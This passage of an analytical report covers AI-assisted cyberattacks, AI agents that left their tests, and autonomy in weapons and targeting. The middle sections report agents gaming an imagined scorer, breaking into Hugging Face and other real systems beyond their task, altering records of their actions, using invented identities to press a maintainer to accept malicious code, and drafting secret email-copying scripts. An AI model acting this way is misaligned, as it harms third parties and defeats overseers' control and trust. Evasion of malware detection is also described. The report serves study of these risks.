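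The attackers also relied mostly on ordinary open-source security tools, many of which have automated parts of hacking for years. The attack at times reached several operations per second, too fast for a person to have been typing the commands. Anthropic argues that this pace proves the AI was working autonomously, but a simple script can send requests just as fast without making any decisions.

Claude's mistakes also supported the critics' case. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check every result, which Anthropic accepts is still an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. They also succeeded against only a handful of the 30 targets, although many of these were probably well defended.

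AISI's tests give the critics some support. Claude Opus 4.6, released months after this campaign, never finished the simulated attack on a company, so it would be surprising if an older model had broken into large companies without human help. But people did help GTG-1002's agents by choosing the targets and discarding false findings, and a real company may have a weakness that the simulated one doesn't.

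Later cases make Anthropic's general claim more believable. By September 2026, it had found attackers of every kind it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, working in a similar way. Some had also partly solved the problem of invented results. One criminal's software retested each finding to check that the access worked before adding it to a report. Such checks are easy for a stolen password, which either opens an account or doesn't, but harder for a judgement about which documents matter to a foreign ministry.

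Nothing published since has confirmed the figure of 80% to 90% for GTG-1002 itself. The critics were probably right that the evidence couldn't support such a precise number, but anyone who concluded that attackers would not soon delegate this much work was wrong. Anthropic has partly answered the complaint about evidence by including indicators of compromise for several cases in its 2026 report.

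### Espionage and theft in 2026

The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported a fairly modest change, with attackers using AI to study victims, deceive people and write malware more productively. By May, attackers were delegating more to AI. Google described a group with suspected links to China that had set agents to work against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The agents chose which tool to use next. Google also described Android malware that sent a description of the screen to one of Google's own models and then carried out the taps and swipes the model returned.

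Anthropic's September report covers December 2025 to August 2026. Its most elaborate espionage case is GTG-20006, which it links to the Russian hacking group Midnight Blizzard. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and was especially interested in military drones. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the software kit for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

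A person made each targeting decision in GTG-20006, but other parts of the operation ran without human involvement. Scheduled programs renewed the group's stolen access and emptied victims' cloud storage. Agents also checked whether security products detected the group's malware and, if so, rewrote it until the products no longer did. Detection normally slows an attacker down, because someone has to rebuild the tool. Anthropic says that, "at least in theory", defenders lose some or all of this advantage if agents can rebuild the malware faster than defenders can recognise the new version. It doesn't report how often the group's agents managed this.

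Criminals delegated more to agents than these spies did. Anthropic describes several operators it suspects belong to ShinyHunters, a loose group known for stealing data and demanding payment. One of them broke into a software supplier and used its systems to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The operator then spent about 34 hours collecting login tokens for more than 40 companies, with agents doing nearly all the work. Another intrusion went from a single stolen token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

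A single French-speaking hacktivist targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and broke into at least 14 of them. The hacktivist took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions, and built a website where anyone could search by name for people linked to a political movement. One person might have done this without AI, but probably not against so many organisations in one spring.

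GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking operators that included two computer science undergraduates, kept agents searching for software flaws while the operators were away. The agents found more than a dozen possible new flaws in one month. The group targeted about 50 organisations worldwide, but Anthropic says its members concentrated their hands-on work exclusively on victims in China. Anthropic also says the group took citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency. Either agents took those records without hands-on work by a person, or Anthropic's account oversimplifies the division between human and automated work.

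A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, trying to get access to an unreleased Claude model. The criminal tried more than a dozen approaches, and all of them failed. However, the criminal did steal AI access keys from one supplier and used them to continue the attacks at the victim's expense.

Attackers who use stolen access to AI can pay almost nothing for an attack. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* reports cases in which criminals ran up AI bills of more than $100,000 a day on victims' accounts. AISI's cost figures therefore overstate what some criminals would pay.

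### Leaving the agent to attack

Google's September report describes a criminal who broke into an organisation's cloud system and used it as a base for stealing other people's credentials. According to CyberInsider, a security news site, the criminal gave written instructions to agents, which ran scans, fixed errors and changed network addresses without continuous human input. The criminal planned, built and launched the campaign in less than six hours, as ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* also reports. The campaign eventually yielded thousands of credentials.

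Google noted that none of the techniques were new. It also said in September that it had not seen attackers run a fully autonomous process for finding and exploiting zero-days (flaws with no fix yet). One Chinese-linked espionage group had tried to design an agent that would explore targets by itself, but the agent never got past development.

Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a case in which a Chinese-speaking hacker controlled an agent through a messaging app. The agent, which ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek, looked for targets, found tools and started attacks on its own. The hacker also set up several other models and exploited some weaknesses manually. Unit 42 attributes the confirmed impact to this manual work, so the agent's autonomy in starting attacks does not show that it caused the damage.

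On 16 November 2026, Google announced that it had found a tool called exploit_agent on a server that its operator had left open to the internet. The tool monitored security updates to popular web software. It compared the code before and after each update to find the flaw the developers had fixed, which would remain on websites that hadn't installed the update. It then wrote an attack and launched it without requiring approval. Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that this was the first example her team had identified of an attacker automating the whole sequence.

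This doesn't contradict Google's September statement, because exploit_agent used flaws that already had a fix. Those flaws are easier to exploit, since the update shows where to look.

The server also held data stolen from victims, and the traces suggested a particular interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google doesn't establish that exploit_agent's own attacks obtained the data. Google also doesn't say how many victims there were. Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent* notes that Russian comments in the configuration aren't reliable proof of who ran the tool. The discovery is strong evidence that someone built a tool to attack without approval, but weaker evidence of how well it worked.

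Other findings in the same report give reasons to doubt the success rate, since many AI-generated attacks failed. After developers fixed two flaws in the programming language PHP in October, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared that were probably written by AI and didn't work. Vanderlee expects attackers to make up for failures by reaching more targets. To use invented numbers, a careful hacker who succeeds against half of 20 targets gets into ten, while a clumsy agent that succeeds against 1% of 5,000 gets into 50. This works for criminals who will rob anyone, but it is less useful to a spy who needs to enter one particular ministry without alerting it.

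### Weapons that agents helped to build

Anthropic's September report also covers people who used Claude agents to write software for physical weapons. Anthropic reports no attacks carried out with that software.

The case closest to an autonomous weapon is GTG-27005, a small team of Russian freelancers who set out to build a swarm of attack drones. Claude agents wrote and tested the code. In the team's design, a small language model on each drone could select targets, including people, and detonate the explosive without human approval. The team trained its image recognition on footage of fighting in Ukraine and sorted targets into "enemy" and "friendly". It tested the swarm in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards. Anthropic found ties to a regional university but doesn't believe the team was a Russian state body.

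In northern Yemen, another group used Claude instead of human software engineers to write software for a guided rocket. One copy of the model wrote the code while others did research or reviewed the work. The group test-fired a rocket and asked Claude within hours why the test had failed.

A Chinese researcher used Claude to build decision-support software that ranked an enemy's radars and air defences by value and vulnerability, and assigned aircraft to jam them. Partway through, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Another user in China had Claude write a specification for a system that aims and times weapons against torpedoes, along with a proposal of more than 200 pages. Claude also criticised each draft in the role of a hostile expert.

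An agent can have much more or much less freedom to act than the weapon it helps build, so the number of human decisions during development is little indication of how freely the finished weapon can act. A drone team can approve every line of an agent's code and still build a drone that kills without anyone's approval. An agent could also design a missile almost unsupervised, and an officer could still have to authorise each launch.

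Anthropic can ban users to stop them from getting further help, but it can't delete the software they have saved. The drones were meant to carry their own language model, and the Yemeni group had already built simulation tools that didn't need Claude.

### Who decided what

The table compares seven of the cyber cases. The entries under "confirmed harm" are what the reporting company says it confirmed or observed, and outsiders have verified few of them.

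| Case | Who chose the target | Who approved the attack | What the agents decided | Confirmed harm | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002, 2025 | A person | A person directed it | How to carry out the person's instructions | Data theft and extortion at 17 or more organisations | Anthropic |
| GTG-1002, 2025 | A person | A person, at set points | How to get in, which credentials to test, which data looked valuable | A handful of intrusions among about 30 targets | Anthropic |
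| GTG-20006, 2026 | A person, each time | A person directed intrusions, but some theft ran on a schedule | How to rewrite detected malware and run routine steps | Stolen mail, drone software and identity records | Anthropic |
| Suspected ShinyHunters members, 2026 | People set the goals | No separate approval reported for most steps | How to explore each network and extract data | Data theft from hundreds or thousands of companies through their suppliers | Anthropic |
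| Six-hour credential theft, 2026 | A person set the task, and agents scanned for victims | No continuous human input | How to manage scans and fix errors | Thousands of stolen credentials | Google |
| DeepSeek agent, 2026 | The agent, at least in part | Nobody for some attacks, a person for others | Which targets and tools to try | Impact from the manual attacks | Unit 42 |
| exploit_agent, 2026 | Apparently the operator, by type of website | Nobody | Which flaw an update had fixed and how to attack it | Stolen data on the server, with no proven link to the tool's own attacks | Google |

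The people in these cases gave up approval of individual steps much more readily than control over whom to attack and how to profit. Anthropic finds the same pattern across its report. An obvious reason is that a badly chosen victim can bring in the police or, for a state, cause a diplomatic crisis, whereas a bad technical step wastes a few minutes. The DeepSeek agent is a partial exception, and exploit_agent may be another if its operator specified only a type of website.

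More autonomous attacks weren't always more harmful. Anthropic says that people directed every step of several of the most serious intrusions. Autonomy reduces the labour needed to attack each victim, so its clearest effect should be to increase the number of victims.

### What the reporting companies see and sell

Most of these accounts come from companies that sell AI, cybersecurity or both. Anthropic ends its report on GTG-1002 by arguing that the abilities the attackers used also make Claude crucial for defence. Frightening accounts of autonomous attackers help Google sell a product called Google AI Threat Defense. The Free Press Journal's *Google Says 'Era Of Autonomous Attacks Has Arrived'* reports that Google told readers that people can't defend at human speed against attacks at machine speed, and pointed them to the product.

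But a report that criminals used Claude to rob hundreds of companies also embarrasses Claude's maker. The company's commercial interest is a better reason to doubt the adjectives and the claims to be "first" than to doubt that the attacks happened. Outside sources occasionally support the reports. In July 2026, for example, Microsoft published its own account of the method GTG-20006 used against hotel guests, which helps confirm the thefts but not what the AI contributed to them.

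The selection of cases is probably a bigger problem than dishonesty. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases and doesn't consider them typical. Attacks with more autonomy are more novel, so a series of such reports would show rising autonomy even if most criminals had hardly changed their methods. Google's chief analyst John Hultquist has said that people can assume all attackers use AI in some capacity, which may well be right but would include a fraudster who only asks a chatbot to correct a letter.

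Each reporter also sees only part of an attack. An AI company can read what an attacker asked its model to do, but may not know what happened on the victim's network. It can't see what the attacker does after switching to another company's model or running one privately, as the builder of the air-defence software did alongside Claude. An attacker using stolen keys can also appear to be the customer who owns them. If attackers respond to bans by moving to private models, AI companies could report fewer attacks while the real number rises.

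Companies that investigate break-ins see the damage but seldom the instructions behind it, and a command in a victim's records looks the same whether a person or an agent wrote it. In August 2026, attackers exploited two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages printers, and hit hundreds of organisations. Investigators concluded only that the attackers had probably used AI. France's cybersecurity agency wrote in February 2026 that it knew of no AI-assisted attack on French organisations in 2025, according to Journal de l'économie's *Un seuil important a été dépassé*. There may have been no such attacks, or the agency may have been unable to recognise them.

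Google had unusually good evidence about exploit_agent because the tool and the stolen data were on the same open server, but it had no evidence linking the two. To document an attack completely, investigators would need the attacker's instructions, the agent's log and the victim's records. Getting all three would probably require police to seize the attacker's computers.

Google has at least made predictions that others can check. In its November report, it expected agents to carry out simple attacks with almost no human involvement within one to three months, and sophisticated attacks fully autonomously within three to six. The six months end in mid-May 2027.

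### Agents on the defending side

Defenders started using agents at about the same time. In July 2025, Google announced that its agent Big Sleep had found a serious flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that attackers already knew about and were about to exploit. Bell reports in *Google’s AI agent ‘Big Sleep’ just stopped a cyberattack before it started* that Google fixed the flaw before it did any damage. Like the attackers' agents, Big Sleep had help from people, in this case Google's threat researchers, who provided information about the expected attack. Google also has an agent called CodeMender that repairs flaws automatically. Anthropic's investigators used Claude to analyse the large amount of data that GTG-1002 left behind.

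In another case, several criminal groups planned to use a zero-day flaw against many victims at once. Google believes they found the flaw with AI, partly because the attack code included an invented severity score. Google warned the software's maker, and the warning may have stopped the plan before anyone was harmed.

Defending agents have some advantages. They can read a company's own code and records, and nobody is trying to ban them. Google also says the attack tools it has studied currently give up stealth for speed, so a company that watches its network has a fair chance of noticing them.

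Finding and fixing flaws faster doesn't protect anyone until they install the fix. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, made this point to Information Age about exploit_agent, which used the fixes as its guide. If defending agents doubled the number of published fixes and companies installed them no faster, attackers would have twice as many clues. The attack on PaperCut began four days after the flaws became public. If companies installed updates once a month, on dates spread evenly over 30 days, about 87% of them would still be exposed on the fourth day.

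Automatic updates would close much of that gap, and Google recommends them even for small websites. But a faulty update, or one that an attacker has tampered with, then reaches everyone at once. Companies face a similar tradeoff when they decide what an agent that responds to intruders may do without asking. Letting it disconnect a suspicious laptop is a small risk, because someone can reconnect the laptop in the morning. In a hospital, an agent with the same permission over every machine could shut down the network in response to a false alarm and cause the kind of disruption an attacker would want.

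## Case reports: agents that went beyond their task on real networks

The spies and criminals in the previous cases wanted to harm somebody. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to attack it. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and meant them to attack only practice targets inside a closed network. Within weeks, the UK's AI Security Institute and other testers reported agents that had also targeted real people and organisations.

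### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a specified weakness in a program into a working attack. An agent proves it has succeeded by capturing a hidden flag. OpenAI says in its technical report that it switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking, to measure what the models could do without them. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access.

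On 8 July, some agents found they could leave messages for each other, and one of them started what became the main message board. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The others ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use in a more restricted form.

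The agents ran their own code on 41 of the machines that process datasets for Hugging Face and took full control of at least one server. They obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access in several parts of the company's systems.

Hugging Face shut OpenAI's agents out on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't connect the intrusion with its agents until 20 July. An armed force that took as long to notice might have to answer a foreign government's accusation before it knew whether its own agents were responsible.

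### A check that didn't exist

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study dangerous behaviour in AI systems, sent three investigators to OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) trace the attack mainly to how the agents thought the test would be scored.

Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible because the specified weakness doesn't allow an attack. According to OpenAI, no model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task came up there about 47 times as often as a solved one.

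Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without carrying out the attack. They could have passed by submitting these flags, but they had read the research paper describing the test and concluded that a scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up any such check, but the agents spent days looking for ways to deceive it and broke into Hugging Face largely in the hope of finding clues about how it worked.

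Fortune (2026) gave a simpler motive in July, reporting that the models were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI's own report still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. The two motives overlap. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or the records of other attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60. An AI model classified these motives, and Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check its work closely.

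The difference matters to anyone who would use such agents as weapons. An officer might foresee that an agent would go after whatever it needed for its mission, but would find it much harder to foresee that the agent would attack a third party because it was wrong about how someone would judge its performance.

The agents often recognised that they were exceeding their task. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". At least one agent refused to take part, and a few others limited what they did. Between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none did.

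### What "coordination" meant

The agents shared information from the start. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face passwords on the public internet and immediately posted them on the agents' shared message board. The next day, an agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, and another confirmed on the board that it worked. Hundreds of agents then stopped what they were doing and joined in, including more than 90% of the 533 already using the board.

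The agents also divided the work. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of them to other agents. When the investigators picked 30 agents at random, nine had received work that traced back to this agent. During the attack, other agents took over as coordinators and gave each participant a "lane" to work in.

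The agents developed rules for objecting. One asked the board for consent to email a real researcher and request access to private data. Another vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), and the first agent obeyed. The system worked less well when an agent with a riskier proposal gave the others about 40 seconds to object, heard nothing and went ahead.

There is less evidence of a common plan. Agents with impossible tasks shared the aim of getting a passing score, but none seems to have planned the break-in from the beginning. It grew out of one agent's suggestion that the others look for passwords. The agent that had organised much of the earlier work played only a minor part. Many agents joined with just a vague hope of finding something useful, and only 25 of the 100 in the busiest hour gave an assignment or the division of labour as a reason.

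Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others, occasionally under heavy pressure from the agents that recruited them. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even with much more time. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of "emergent agency" among advanced AI agents. This case comes fairly close, because the group had abilities that its members lacked. It is less clear that the group had a goal of its own, since most members individually had the same goal and OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate.

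The attack faded after many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish. The eleven most important coordinators had all stopped by then. A defender might be able to disable such a group by removing its coordinators, but too many ordinary members stopped with them to be sure.

The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the account of why the agents acted as they did. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, and they warn that the model may have been too charitable or even misleading. OpenAI set the period they could investigate, agreed on seven questions with them, and could remove confidential information from their report. Some agents had also altered the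 record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts, although the changes the investigators found were small tests.

### The Institute's 122 runs

OpenAI's agents reached the internet against the company's wishes. In late July, AISI deliberately gave agents internet access so they could download tools for a hacking challenge on a simulated network. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and, like OpenAI, switched off the classifiers. In 10 of the runs (about 8%), agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations.

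Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%), and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. The runs weren't fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort, so the 8% is a poor estimate of how often a new agent would do the same.

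In that effort, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent messages and files directly to people so that they or their AI coding tools would run them.

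The maintainer refused. GPT-6 Astra later used fake accounts on simulated developers, which didn't show whether real developers would believe them. In this case, at least one real developer did not. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it says that several attempts came close to succeeding and failed because a person was paying attention. Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, and an agent can easily approach a large number of them.

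AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it wasn't clear that models with safety training needed that instruction. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within its limits. But agents crossed those limits in other runs where they had everything they needed. AISI can't say whether or when Mythos 5 understood that the people it was deceiving were real.

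### Similar cases elsewhere

Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, counts five cases from July and August in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta left a test and reached the systems of real organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) describes breaches dating back to April.

A later case involved Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, an article on a Russian technology site. YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) reports a forensic inquiry in Australia. The table compares these cases.

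| Developer | Setting | What the agents did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Misconfigured hacking tests | Broke into three organisations, and a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems | Anadolu Agency |
| Meta | A test environment | Reached the systems of an outside organisation | Cross |
| Google, reportedly | An outside company's experiment with an impossible task | Probed the live website of the research group Epoch AI and posed as its staff | AndreyEx |
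| OpenAI | Testing | Read non-public files and wrote files to an internal Australian government server | YAC News |

In the Google case, the company Trajectory Labs asked roughly 40 agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. The agents looked for administrators' passwords and private test records. Epoch AI set up a decoy for them, which received 36,411 requests in three hours. Epoch AI couldn't independently confirm which model the agents were running.

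When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the website, some agents recognised the copy and went back to the real one. The common explanation for such behaviour, that the agent thinks nothing around it is real, is hard to apply to agents that could tell the two sites apart and preferred the real one.

OpenAI later told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). In November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI suspects, but is not certain, that its training against prompt injection caused this.

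### Which causes would remain outside a test

Most of the failures in these tests could also happen in a military or criminal operation, where some would be harder to prevent.

Poorly drawn boundaries are the easiest cause to fix in a test, because a test seldom needs contact with other people's systems and the company can isolate its agents properly. An attack always needs that contact, so its boundary is a list of permitted targets, which may be out of date or too broad.

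Impossible tasks are probably more common in real attacks than in tests. Test designers try to make sure that each task has a solution, whereas a well-defended ministry may have no weakness that an agent can find. GTG-1002's agents got into only a handful of about 30 targets. If the agents had responded to each failure by looking for help in some other organisation's systems, the operation could have had many more victims, and the operators might not have known who those victims were.

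OpenAI stresses that its agents lacked the safeguards in customers' versions. In early experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that its usual instructions and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside its task. An attacker would have to do without the classifiers, but an armed force could still tell its agents to stay within bounds and have a second model review risky actions.

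Making each agent a hundred times less likely to attack may also provide less protection against a group than against a single agent. It would reduce 700 attackers to seven, but in July one agent found the passwords, another was the first to run code on Hugging Face's machines, and most of the others followed.

The agents' persistence came partly from training. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded the research model for results the model got by going outside its limits, and that the model probed its surroundings more often as training went on. Agents were also more likely to join the message board the longer they could work. Attackers want persistent agents, so this cause would be fully present in a war or a robbery, and a criminal might not mind the extra victims.

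Agents would also have more opportunity to influence each other. Nobody gave the agents the idea of attacking Hugging Face, whereas in the infection experiments someone had to plant the first malicious instruction. OpenAI had tried to keep its agents apart, but anyone who uses orchestration has to connect them deliberately, as GTG-1002's operators did. If somebody reads the messages, an official channel is at least easier to monitor than one the agents improvise.

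Some features of these cases are mainly found in testing. Few attackers would set tens of thousands of agents to work on the same puzzles. An agent in a real operation has no exam to cheat on, but it may be scored in a similar way. If a commander's software scored agents by how many enemy systems they disabled, the agents would have a reason to find out how the software counted them.

### Loss of control or poor security

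Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told an audience in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. He pointed out that the agents had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's own computer systems. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that a more capable group of agents that behaved similarly could take over the whole internet in 6 to 12 months. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* quotes the essay.

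Others think OpenAI ran its tests carelessly. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings or failed to act on them. IANS states its view in the title of *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026).

OpenAI's chronology supports them. Its agents had been leaving each other messages since May. On 27 June, staff investigating an alert found agents using an improvised message board, and advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service. They made repairs and resumed testing two days later, and the agents had a new board within about a day.

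It is hard to believe that the Hugging Face intrusion was a publicity stunt to show off powerful products, though the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators suspected one. Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew of its own part in it, and California has since sued OpenAI, as YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) reports.

A United Nations scientific panel uses "loss of control" for a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. By that definition the term fits, because OpenAI had failed to constrain its agents. But people could stop the agents once they noticed them. Hugging Face cut off their access within about two days of the first serious intrusion, and AISI ended all its runs within an hour of its alert. These records contain no case of agents surviving a determined attempt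 to shut them down, which Amodei's scenario seems to require. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances.

Poor security can't explain everything either. If it could, capable models should behave much alike under the same conditions, but in AISI's test Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one. The comparison is imperfect because later agents built on what earlier ones had left. OpenAI's transcripts are stronger evidence because they show agents recognising a limit and deciding to ignore it. Better isolation would probably have protected Hugging Face, but it wouldn't have changed the agents' decision.

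## Field reports: autonomy in weapons, targeting and military hacking

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to stay inside a test, but armed forces are deliberately giving machines more freedom. In Ukraine, some drones complete an attack after losing contact with their pilots. In the war with Iran that began in February 2026, the US military used software that suggests and ranks targets. The US Army wants AI agents that can attack an enemy's network with very little supervision.

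The machine makes different decisions in each case. A drone usually works out how to reach a target that a person has picked. Targeting software influences which targets people consider, and in what order. The kind of hacking agent the Army wants would make nearly every decision after its operator had set the target, including which other computers to enter on the way.

### Drones that finish the attack

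The pilot of a small attack drone normally watches video from its camera and steers it by radio. A jammer floods the same frequencies with noise, so the video breaks up and the pilot's commands don't arrive. The jamming is usually worst near the end of the flight, when the drone is close to the enemy's jammer and far from its pilot, so a drone that needs steering until impact tends to fail shortly before it reaches its target.

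Terminal guidance lets a drone continue its attack after jamming cuts the link to its pilot. While the link still works, the pilot marks a target on the screen. A computer on the drone then finds the marked object in each new camera frame and steers towards it without needing a signal from the pilot. Transformer reports that this computer can be a Raspberry Pi, a cheap board popular with hobbyists.

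Even then, the drone makes some decisions that matter. If the marked truck drives behind a building and two trucks come out, the drone has to follow one of them, and nobody can correct it.

Drones such as the Bumblebee are less accurate than skilled human pilots, according to Transformer, which doesn't give a hit rate. An army might still prefer them because jamming can cut a pilot's radio link. Suppose a skilled pilot hits the target in 60% of flights that keep their link, but jamming cuts the link in three flights out of four. The pilot then hits with 15% of the drones launched. A drone that hits 40% of the time, with or without a link, does more than twice as well. A real hit rate would therefore be hard to interpret unless we knew how heavy the jamming was and whether the figure included drones that never reached a target.

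Terminal guidance doesn't help if the jammer cuts the link before the pilot has marked a target. The drone can then turn back, crash or look for a target by itself. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct human control. A drone that does this meets the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon system.

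Semafor makes this claim in one sentence of a short news item, without saying how many drones can do this, whether they attack people or only vehicles, or how often they choose the wrong target. Earlier in the year, Transformer wrote that weapons in Ukraine could find and pursue targets independently, but that people were still involved somewhere in the process. Both accounts could be right, because a unit may have drones that can choose targets but keep that function switched off. Transformer notes that human involvement is sometimes only a software choice, so an army could end it without changing anything visible on the drone.

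Choosing a target is also harder than following one. Both armies in Ukraine use many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles, so a drone could identify a vehicle's type correctly and still attack its own side. The danger to civilians depends heavily on where the drone searches. A drone that attacks any truck it finds will probably hit soldiers on an empty stretch of the front, but could easily hit civilians in a town.

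### Swarms

A swarm is a group of drones that share what they see and divide the work among themselves. *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, describes US Air Force projects in which several uncrewed aircraft would exchange data and adapt to threats together. According to the study, such swarms could deceive and overwhelm even modern defences.

Most of this is still planned. In 2026, the Pentagon offered $100 million in a competition to develop drone swarms that obey spoken commands. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief whose companies supply the Bumblebee, has described an ideal force with one layer of drones for surveillance and another for bombing. Anthropic reported no attacks with the swarm that the Russian freelancers were building.

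A swarm would make it harder to keep a human in the loop. If an operator had one minute to approve attacks by 50 drones, they would have 1.2 seconds for each decision. The operator could more realistically approve an area and a type of target, then let the swarm decide which drone attacks what, without reviewing each target.

Errors can spread through a swarm as they do through other groups of agents, so if one drone mistakes a bus for a target, the rest could attack it too. Swarms are still vulnerable to jamming because the drones need to communicate with each other. If the enemy also blocks those links, each drone needs instructions for working alone, and two drones may attack the same target or leave another unattacked.

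### Lavender's ten percent

Israel's war in Gaza made AI targeting widely known before the war with Iran. Israel used a system called Lavender to mark individuals as suspected militants and another called Gospel to propose buildings as targets. According to the Belfer Center, both systems draw on satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage.

Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* gives Lavender a "10% false positive rate". People use that phrase to mean either that 10% of the names on a list are wrong or that the software wrongly marks 10% of everyone who is not a militant. Suppose a territory has a million adults, 30,000 of them militants. Under the first meaning, a list of 30,000 names contains 3,000 people who are not militants. Under the second, the list contains 97,000 such people, about three-quarters of the names even if the software also found every militant.

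The first meaning is more likely, since an army could hardly use a list that was mostly wrong. That error rate is still serious when being listed may lead to an airstrike. If staff approved names within seconds, as some accounts of the Gaza war describe, they would probably leave most of the 3,000 on the list. Even a perfect list would not show how many relatives and neighbours were near each militant when the bomb fell.

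### What Maven does

The US military's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, built largely by Palantir. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) explains that the Pentagon started Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage. It now combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence on enemy troops, and gives commanders options for dealing with a threat. At the start of the Iran war, Anthropic's Claude was part of Maven and let users question the system in ordinary language.

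Maven suggested targets for the Iran campaign, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post investigation carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) adds that Maven helped choose the weapons. People still had to approve the targets. Legal advisers normally review each one, and a three-star commander usually gives final approval. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that humans would "always make final decisions" on what to shoot.

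Maven is therefore a decision-support system, but its rankings influence which targets commanders consider. A commander can reject a suggested target but can't easily notice a better one far down the list.

Maven's use has grown quickly. Republic World reports more than 20,000 military users by mid-2025, and *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) puts the number above 100,000 in September 2026. Not all of them choose targets, because the military also uses Maven for logistics. In earlier exercises, according to Republic World, 20 soldiers with Maven did work that had needed 2,000 people during the Iraq war. This saves labour but leaves far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

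### Eighty-six seconds per target

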